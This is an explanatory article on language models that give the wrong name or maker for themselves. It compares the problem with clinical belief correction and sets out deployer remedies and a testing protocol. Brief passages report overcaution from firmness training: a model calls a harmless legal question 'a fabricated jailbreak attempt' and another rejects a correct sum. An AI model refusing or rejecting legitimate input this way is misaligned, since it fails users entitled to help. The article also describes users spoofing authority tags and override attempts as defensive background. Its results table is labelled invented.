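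Metacognitive training teaches people about jumping to conclusions, inflexibility and overconfidence in errors. It tries to correct these habits of reasoning instead of a particular delusion. Moritz, Menon and colleagues (2022) explain in *Metacognitive training for psychosis (MCT)* that confidence in decisions became one of the program's main targets as it developed. A person may keep a wrong idea but become unsure enough to check it.

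*Immediate and Sustained Outcomes and Moderators Associated With Metacognitive Training for Psychosis* (Penney, Sauvé and colleagues, 2022) combined 40 reports covering 1,816 people and found that metacognitive training reduced both delusions and the biases it targets. But a later review of meta-analyses, *Metacognitive training for psychosis (MCT)*, found a significant effect on delusions in only three out of five, between 0.38 and 0.64 standard deviations, and graded the evidence as weak. Some effects may also fade, according to a meta-analysis described in *Evidence-based psychosocial interventions in schizophrenia*. Patients reflected more on their own thinking both immediately after training and at later follow-up, but the drop in how sure they were of themselves appeared only immediately after training.

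### People who denied their own paralysis

The closest human parallel to a corrected self-belief comes from neurology. After a stroke, some people who can't move one side of their body insist that they can, a condition called anosognosia for hemiplegia. *Restoring awareness* (Besharati, Crucianelli and Fotopoulou, 2014) describes a 76-year-old woman, LM, whose left side was completely paralyzed. She said she could walk and clap her hands, and remembered walking around the ward.

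Fotopoulou and colleagues (2009) filmed a patient, LM, answering questions about her paralysis, then played 90 seconds of the film to her. She immediately said that she had not been very realistic and that the video had changed her mind. She was still aware of her paralysis four weeks later. Her memory and reasoning scores had not changed, but she now scored above the mean for depression.

LM's doctors could have told her everything that the video showed. Patients with this condition typically go on denying the paralysis even when someone moves the paralyzed arm into view. Besharati and colleagues offer two explanations for the video's effect. It let LM see herself from outside, as others did, and it let her watch when she was not trying to move.

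An experiment supports the second explanation. Patients who denied their paralysis watched a realistic artificial hand that stayed still. They were more likely to report that it had moved if they had intended to move it themselves than if they expected someone else to move it. Their intention seems to have overridden what they saw, and a person watching a recording has no such intention. But the experiment did not use video, so it can't show that the lack of intention changed LM's mind.

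*Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2025) found published video studies of only four patients. The first was LM. The next two were in a 2015 study, 15 and 89 days after their strokes according to *Metacognition and Perspective-Taking in Alzheimer's Disease*, and both became aware of their paralysis. The fourth patient, in 2024, improved dramatically and then relapsed. Kim and colleagues list LM's recovery as permanent, but a four-week follow-up is weak evidence for that.

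Many patients recover awareness without treatment. In a study of 58 people with damage to the right side of the brain, 38% were unaware of their paralysis after three days, 18% after a week and 5% after six months. Spontaneous recovery is therefore a plausible explanation for improvement over several sessions in the first weeks. It is a weaker explanation for LM, whose change came straight after the video, and for the patient at 89 days, who was past the period when most people recover.

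Cocchini and Della Sala (2010) warn that some patients who seem to have recovered may just have heard the same questions so often that they know which answer the doctor wants. Another patient, ED, said "I am not so sure, but the doctors are the experts", and concluded that she must have had a stroke. She accepted the correction because she trusted the doctors, but her own sense of the matter had hardly changed.

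Watching oneself may not be essential, at least in other conditions. Besharati and colleagues describe a study of 40 people with schizophrenia, in which 21 watched a video of themselves recorded while they were psychotic and 19 watched an actor with the same symptoms. Insight improved in both groups, with no clear difference between them. The study had no group that watched neither video, so the videos may not have caused the improvement. If they did, seeing the symptoms from the outside may matter more than whether the person on screen is oneself.

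Failed attempts can also improve awareness. Kim and colleagues include a study of four patients with long-standing denial who attempted actions, failed, and analyzed what had gone wrong. The patients' awareness improved, whereas treatments designed for a related problem, the neglect of one side of space, did little for awareness. All the evidence so far comes from very small groups. Something similar but cruder happened when Bing offered to recall an earlier conversation and then produced an empty box.

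### Where the comparison breaks down

Therapy relies on a patient's distress, relationship with the therapist, and memories of the last session, none of which a model has in the same form within one conversation.

Memory may be the most serious difference between patients and chatbots. In the study by Milton and colleagues, most of the benefit of the gentle approach appeared during the six weeks after treatment ended. In the session-by-session study, the patients who improved most were still 80% convinced after nine sessions. For a chatbot, each new conversation is a first session, and its belief does not change between messages. If the gentle method works by giving people something to think about later, it may do nothing for a model.

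Distress brings people to therapy, but it can also make the truth harder to accept, as LM's depression score suggests. A model can produce distressed sentences, as Bing did about its memory, but nobody has shown that distress makes a model keep naming the wrong maker. The Feeling Safe modules on sleep and worry have no obvious equivalent in models. Reactance might have one, because models learn from human arguments and may have learned that people hold their views more firmly when contradicted.

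Researchers take the relationship between patient and therapist seriously enough that the Feeling Safe trial controlled for it. Patients in the comparison group had months of weekly befriending sessions with the same therapists, so that kindness alone could not explain the results. A chatbot usually has no such relationship with the user who corrects it, and it cannot tell whether the user is playing a prank.

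Even the word "delusion" fits badly, because a delusion is a belief that the patient's culture doesn't share, and an assistant that calls itself ChatGPT is repeating what a great many assistants say. LM could also check her belief by looking at her paralyzed arm, whereas a model can't observe its own weights or its maker.

Unlike therapists, researchers can return a model to exactly the same state and repeat a conversation a thousand times with one sentence changed. This would have let Milton and colleagues separate the effect of order from the effect of tone.

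### Three lessons to test on models

The indirect approach is the easiest to try. A researcher could take a model that reliably but wrongly says OpenAI made it and, in half the runs, tell it flatly that OpenAI did not. In the other half, the researcher would ask why the model thinks OpenAI made it and what else could explain that evidence, then supply the same facts. The clinical result may not carry over, because confident, authoritative corrections worked better on the models that Slocum and colleagues tested. However, that experiment concerned facts about the world, so its result may not apply to names.

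Having the believer gather the evidence has more support, both in the clinic and in the case of GLM 5.2 reading its configuration file. But a model that looks something up gets a new source of information as well as a new role, so their effects are hard to separate. LM's video suggests a cleaner test. Researchers would show the model a transcript in which it gave the wrong name, attribute the transcript to "an assistant", and ask whether the assistant's claim is justified. They would then reveal that the assistant was the model itself and ask the model again who made it. The model would first judge the claim from outside, without being asked to introduce itself. Following the study of schizophrenia, a second group of runs could use another model's transcript with the same error, and a third could use no transcript.

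An alternative explanation would tell the model why it tends to give the wrong name. For example, the correction could say that the internet is full of ChatGPT's answers, that assistants trained on such text often call themselves ChatGPT, and that DeepSeek made this one. Like the leg movements that the man with the "warm form" came to accept, this explains the old belief rather than only denying it. A test should compare it with a plain correction of the same length, because Sun and colleagues found that repeating a passage changed models' answers about as much as explaining it. If the explanation works better than the plain correction, the model should hold to its correct name more often when a later user insists that it is ChatGPT.

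## What deployers can do about a misidentified model

A deployer can rewrite everything a misidentified model reads before it replies. A company that uses a model through an API controls the system prompt, the tools and the conversation history. One that runs a downloadable model can also change the weights, and one that trains its own model can also change the training data.

The evidence for these remedies is uneven. "Directly tested" means researchers have tried the remedy on models' beliefs about themselves. "Inferred" means the support comes from experiments on other beliefs, or from anecdotes. "Untested" means there is reason to expect the remedy to work, but nobody seems to have checked.

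### Finding out what is wrong

The deployer should first ask the model who it is many times, in every language its customers use, both with the product's system prompt and with an empty one. Sixty samples for each language and system prompt give about a 95% chance of catching an error that occurs 5% of the time. For eight languages, that makes 960 short answers, which cost very little. Some of the questions should be indirect, since Krishna and Jain's prompts exposed errors that plain questions missed.

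| Empty system prompt | Product's system prompt | Likely cause | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right name | Wrong name | Text in the product's own prompt or files | Find the text and delete it |
| Many wrong names | Right name | No settled answer | Keep the prompt |
| One wrong name | Right name | A trained belief that the prompt overrides | Keep the prompt, and test it under challenge |
| One wrong name | Same wrong name | A trained belief that beats the prompt, or a different model behind the endpoint | Check which model is running, then consider retraining |

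The surveys used essentially repeated sampling to measure errors, so that method has been tested directly. The causes in the table are inferred, and an "empty" prompt may still contain text that the provider has added. The last row needs particular care because retraining a model to give the name on the invoice would be a mistake if the provider had supplied a different model, as apparently happened with the endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick.

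### Stating the facts in the system prompt

The easiest remedy is to state the model's name, maker, version and the current date in the system prompt. Anthropic does this in its own apps. The November 9, 2026 version of the app prompt, in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), includes the line "The currently selected version of Claude is Claude Opus 5." Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that updates to the app prompts do not apply to the API, so companies that build on the API have to write their own.

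The word-sorting experiments in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* directly test the effect of telling a model its name, at least for models with no firm answer of their own. Models told that they were Kingo, a model that doesn't exist, came to favor that name too. This is encouraging for a deployer who wants to use a product name the model has never seen. We can only infer that the same line would reliably replace a settled wrong name, such as the OpenAI label that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gives itself.

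In the same experiments, models also favored whichever name the prompt gave them. A deployer who uses a model to compare AI products, or to assess job applicants with ties to AI companies, may therefore do better to leave the name out.

Deployers also have to keep the line accurate. Between July and November 2026, Anthropic updated the list of current models in its Opus 5 prompt from Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 to Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. A company that switches models and forgets to change the line will tell the new model a false name, and the experiments with false names suggest that the model will usually accept it. Software can prevent this by filling in the name from the same setting that selects the model.

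Putting the date early in a prompt can be expensive because it changes every day. Providers often store the processing of a prompt's opening and reuse it for later requests, but only up to the first word that differs. If the date comes first, nothing after it can be reused once the date changes. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, notes that the date in the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 comes a few lines from the end. That position would allow most of the prompt to be reused.

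Anthropic also explains the gap between the current date and the model's training. The July prompt in its *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the end of May 2026 as the limit of Claude's reliable knowledge, with the instruction to answer as "a highly informed individual in May 2026" would when talking to someone from the current date. This presents the difference as time that has passed, which belief revision logic treats as an update rather than a mistake. Whether models resist this framing less is still untested.

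The same prompt covers an event that a model might otherwise mistake for fiction. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two of its models because of US export controls. In the prompt, Anthropic gives the dates, states that Claude "knows about them only from this notice", and asks it not to deny that the suspension happened. A similar note might have helped Gemini 3, which mistook news from after its training for satire. This is untested too, because Anthropic publishes its prompts without results for individual lines.

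### Why the system prompt may count for more than the user

Developers train many models to give the system prompt priority over the user, using conversations in which the two conflict. For example, the system prompt might forbid the model to reveal a password, and the user might then claim that the ban no longer applies. The developers reward replies that follow the system prompt, and the model learns to judge a text's authority by where it appears. When the system prompt names DeepSeek and the user names OpenAI, a model trained this way should favor DeepSeek.

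This kind of training is mainly about instructions, and a name is partly an instruction. "You are DeepSeek V4.1 Flash" assigns a role as well as stating a fact, whereas "Today is December 5, 2026" only states a fact. This may be why models seem to follow the system prompt more on names than on facts. It suggests putting the name in the system prompt and supplying the date both there and through a tool, though this is only an inference.

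A deployer who appends an official-looking correction to a user's message risks having the model dismiss it as a trick. Users can write anything in their messages, and Anthropic warns Claude that they may add tags that "claim to be from Anthropic" and asks it to treat such tags with caution. The deployer can instead put the correction in the system prompt of the next request, since their program sends the whole conversation each time.

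The program can also delete the model's earlier wrong answer before sending the conversation back. This should help, because models were less likely to follow a document after they had already given an answer. That finding comes from questions about films and books, so applying it to questions about the model itself is an inference. The user can also still see the deleted reply and may ask about it.

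### Explaining the error

Anthropic's prompt for Opus 5 prepares Claude for two situations in which the conversation is misleading about which model is answering. Users can switch models partway through a conversation, so the prompt includes a note that earlier messages naming another model "may still be accurate". Anthropic's safeguards also redirect some queries from Claude Fable to Opus 5, in under 5% of sessions on average. A user who selected Fable may then reasonably insist that they are talking to Fable. Because the prompt describes the redirection, Claude can identify itself correctly without accusing the user of anything.

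A deployer could treat a wrong name that comes from training in the same way. The system prompt would give the right name, explain that assistants trained on internet text often call themselves ChatGPT, and add that any earlier reply doing so is a mistake. This approach is untested and repeats the wrong name, so the deployer should compare it with a prompt that states only the right one.

### Giving the model a record to check

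A model can't look up its own identity on the web, so the deployer could provide a tool that reads a configuration record and returns the model's name, maker, version and the current time. The deployer could also instruct the model to use the tool whenever someone disputes one of these facts. The software that runs the model should write the record, and users should not be able to edit it.

The support for this remedy is inferred. GLM 5.2 changed its mind after reading a configuration file, and search results moved the models that Slocum and colleagues had trained on false facts. Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, tested a more explicit version of the idea on ordinary facts. A program stored a very small model's answers and accepted a user's correction to one of them if either of these conditions held:

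- the model's confidence in the stored answer was below 0.75;
- a separate store of documents supported the correction.

The program accepted 44% of true corrections to stored answers and 15% of false ones, so it distinguished between them but still rejected most of the true ones. One likely reason for these rejections is that the document store covered only 34 of the 60 subjects, so many true corrections had nothing to support them. A deployer should be able to do better with a model's beliefs about itself, because there are only a few and the deployer can keep a complete record.

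The rule needs one change before a deployer copies it. As written, it lets a user overwrite any low-confidence answer, even if the document store contradicts the user. For names and dates, the document store should be able to block a correction as well as support one.

Cochinescu also found that a common measure of confidence, the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer, was slightly worse than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Agreement among repeated answers did better, though not well. A right answer scored higher than a wrong one about 66% of the time, against 50% for guessing. These figures come from one small model, but they give some reason to judge how settled a name is by asking the model repeatedly.

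A record can be wrong. If someone copied the name from the provider's price list while the provider was running a different model, the model could replace a correct answer with the wrong name from the record.

### Training the model on its name

A deployer who controls the weights can train the model to give the right name. The usual method is to write questions about the model's identity, with the answers it should give, and mix them into other training examples.

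Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, publishes the sets it used for two of its models. The set in Ai2's *Tulu 3 Datasets* contains 24 different items, each repeated several times. They include "Who built you?", "Are you ChatGPT?" (the answer is no) and a question about the model's favorite drink (the answer is kombucha). Seven of the 24 are blank messages, greetings or random characters. Ai2's *olmo 2 hard coded* adapts the same items for OLMo 2, and one of its entries has an answer but no question.

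All the questions are in English, and every conversation stops after one answer. Neither set includes a user who disputes the model's name. OLMo's Instruct models still sometimes called themselves ChatGPT in the sweep of 190 models. Some of these may be versions trained on different data, but the result suggests that training on a short list of questions doesn't remove the error completely.

Companies that adapt somebody else's model use a much larger share of identity examples. The guides for ms-swift, an open fine-tuning toolkit, call the procedure "self-cognition" training. The recipe in Qwen's *ms swift* combines 600 identity examples with 2,000 general ones, so identity makes up 23% of the data, compared with about 0.02% in Tülu 3's training. According to the Chinese version, the model then identifies itself as "swift-robot", trained by "swift", instead of Qwen, trained by Alibaba Cloud.

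Fine-tuning a model to identify itself correctly takes little time or hardware. ms-swift's *Quick Start* gives an estimate of ten minutes on one consumer graphics card for a model with 4 billion parameters. The recipes use LoRA, a method that trains a small number of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. ms-swift's *Best Practices for Self-Cognition Fine-Tuning* recommends adding these weights throughout the network, on the grounds that changing a model's identity "involves knowledge editing".

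Identity training is standard practice, but no one seems to have published error rates from before and after any of these recipes. The closest measurement is in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), which used adversarial prompts to get models to reveal other models' identities. Models that had only been pretrained did this more than fine-tuned ones. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 did no better than V3, the model it was built from, probably because DeepSeek gave it little further training on its identity. Both results are consistent with identity training helping, but fine-tuning also changes many other things, so the remedy's effectiveness is inferred.

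The advice on what the examples should look like is also an inference. Models used planted facts much better in indirect tasks when the training documents were varied, and Tencent's hy3-preview gave its correct name in Chinese but hardly ever in French. A deployer should therefore write identity examples in every language it supports and include the name in different kinds of text, such as release notes, support tickets and conversations that mention it in passing.

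Too much emphasis on the name can cause a different error. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Chunky Post-Training* that Tülu 3 sometimes credits other companies' models to Ai2. They built a tool that searches training data for the examples most similar to a faulty answer. Of the 1,000 closest matches, 212 came from prompts asking who had created an AI model, though the whole dataset contains only 220 identity prompts. The model had apparently learned to answer such questions with "Ai2", whichever model they are about.

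Adding questions about other models, with the right makers as answers, should limit this, because a comparable addition reduced a similar error that Murray and colleagues reproduced in training. Tülu 3's data include about 250 questions like "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", with answers that reject the premise. The model learned to reject true premises too, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When the researchers added questions about real inventions with ordinary answers, the trained models made this mistake less often and still rejected over 90% of the false premises.

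### Removing other models' names from the data

A developer who trains on another model's outputs can try to remove the other model's name first. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes filters that delete examples that mention a knowledge cutoff or show signs of being written to or by a particular model. It adds that keeping a model's identity after heavy distillation takes "a meaningful amount of data work and system prompt design". Each filtering stage removed at most 1% of most of the datasets.

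The filter's effect on misidentification is untested, because the report doesn't measure which name the model gives for itself after filtering. It should help somewhat, since a model can't copy a sentence it never saw. But a filter that looks for names will miss text that identifies its source in other ways, such as a characteristic refusal or a description of the maker's policies. Labeling the text instead of deleting it is probably not enough, judging by the experiments with planted facts.

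Filtering the training data is possible only before training. A deployer who receives a model that gives the wrong name for itself can't remove the examples that caused the error, and would have to use new identity training or a prompt instead.

### Accepting true corrections without accepting false ones

Every remedy that makes a model easier to correct may also make it easier to mislead. A model that accepts every correction will take any name a user gives it, and that name can change its other answers too, as GLM 5.2's answers on Chinese politics showed. Rejecting all corrections prevents this, but then nobody can correct the model during a conversation if it is wrong about its identity.

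Training a model to be firm can produce absurd results. Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13, and it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. In another test, a user asked whether a model remembered an article of a Chinese law on veterans. The model answered, "No, that's a fabricated jailbreak attempt." Firmness learned from one kind of false claim had apparently spread to harmless questions, and it could easily lead a model to reject true corrections too.

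False corrections can cancel out the benefit of true ones. In Cochinescu's figures, a model accepts 44% of true corrections and 15% of false ones. At those rates, about 293 false corrections lose as many right answers as 100 true ones gain. If false corrections are more than about three times as common as true ones, the model would give more right answers by ignoring both. This could easily happen to a model that usually gives its name correctly, because honest users would rarely have anything to correct, while pranksters would make as many false corrections as before.

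The Franklin experiment suggests that the trade-off between accepting true premises and rejecting false ones is not fixed. The models became better at the first without becoming much worse at the second, because the new examples taught them to tell true premises from false ones using what they already knew about who had invented what. A model with a false belief about itself lacks the corresponding knowledge, so it has to judge a correction by its source.

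The most sensible policy is therefore to make the model easy to correct through the system prompt or a record that only the deployer can change, but hard for a user to correct with an unsupported claim. This policy is an inference from the results on names, search results and stored facts.

When there is no record to check, the model can admit that it doesn't know. Anthropic asks Claude to neither confirm nor deny claims about recent events that it can't verify without a search, and a deployer could ask for the same response to claims about the model's name. In belief revision logic, this would be a contraction, because the model would drop its own belief without adopting the user's. Nobody has tested this on names. The main drawback is that customers who ask a simple question will sometimes get an unhelpful answer, so it is a poor substitute for putting the name in the prompt.

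### Testing whether a correction works

A deployer can check whether a remedy works by running the four tests of a correction, with a false correction as a control. Suppose DeepSeek made the model, but its output usually names OpenAI as the maker.

1. Begin every conversation with the question "Which company made you?" and write the model's usual wrong answer, OpenAI, into its turn, so that all the conversations start in the same way.
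2. Have the user correct it. In 100 conversations, the user says that DeepSeek made it. In another 100, the user says in the same words that Google did.
3. For agreement, record which company the model names in its reply. Then save the conversation and make three copies.
4. For retention, spend ten turns of the first copy on something unrelated, then ask again who made the model.
5. For indirect use, ask in the second copy whose privacy policy covers the text that the user is typing.
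6. For challenge, have the user insist in the third copy that OpenAI made the model after all, then ask once more.

Copying the conversation keeps one test from affecting another. The false name should be one that models readily accept. Mistral would be a bad choice because almost no model agrees that it is Mistral, so any remedy would appear to tell true names from false ones.

For each test, the deployer counts the conversations in which the model names the company given in the correction. The following results are invented. In the first setup, the model has only the user's word. In the second, the deployer has also put the right name in the system prompt and given the model a record to check.

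| Test | User's word only: true correction | User's word only: false correction | Prompt and record: true correction | Prompt and record: false correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 94 | 88 | 97 | 4 |
| Retention | 85 | 76 | 95 | 3 |
| Indirect use | 52 | 45 | 81 | 2 |
| Challenge | 20 | 17 | 90 | 3 |

The model in the first setup was accepting nearly anything, as its responses to the false correction show. Testing only the true correction would have missed this, because the two setups scored almost the same on agreement with it, at 94 and 97.

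A setup's score is the smallest difference, across all tests, when the false column is subtracted from the true column. The first setup scores 3 and the second scores 79. A model that accepts every correction scores 0, as does one that accepts none. With 100 conversations per column, a difference of less than about 10 points could be chance, and no difference in the first setup is larger than that.

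A deployer can also use the test on which the model does worst to decide what to fix next. In the second setup, the model failed to name DeepSeek's privacy policy in 19 of the 100 conversations with a true correction, although it nearly always gave the right maker when asked directly. The deployer could state in the system prompt whose policy applies, then retest with a different indirect question, such as whose documentation a programmer should read. Asking about the privacy policy again would only show that the model can repeat the new line.

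The plan as a whole is untested, although each part resembles something researchers have done. A deployer should set the pass mark before seeing the results, and repeat the tests whenever the model, the prompt or the provider changes. Some changes come without notice. Kimi K3 stopped calling itself Claude within three days, and a deployer testing a remedy over those days would probably have credited the remedy.
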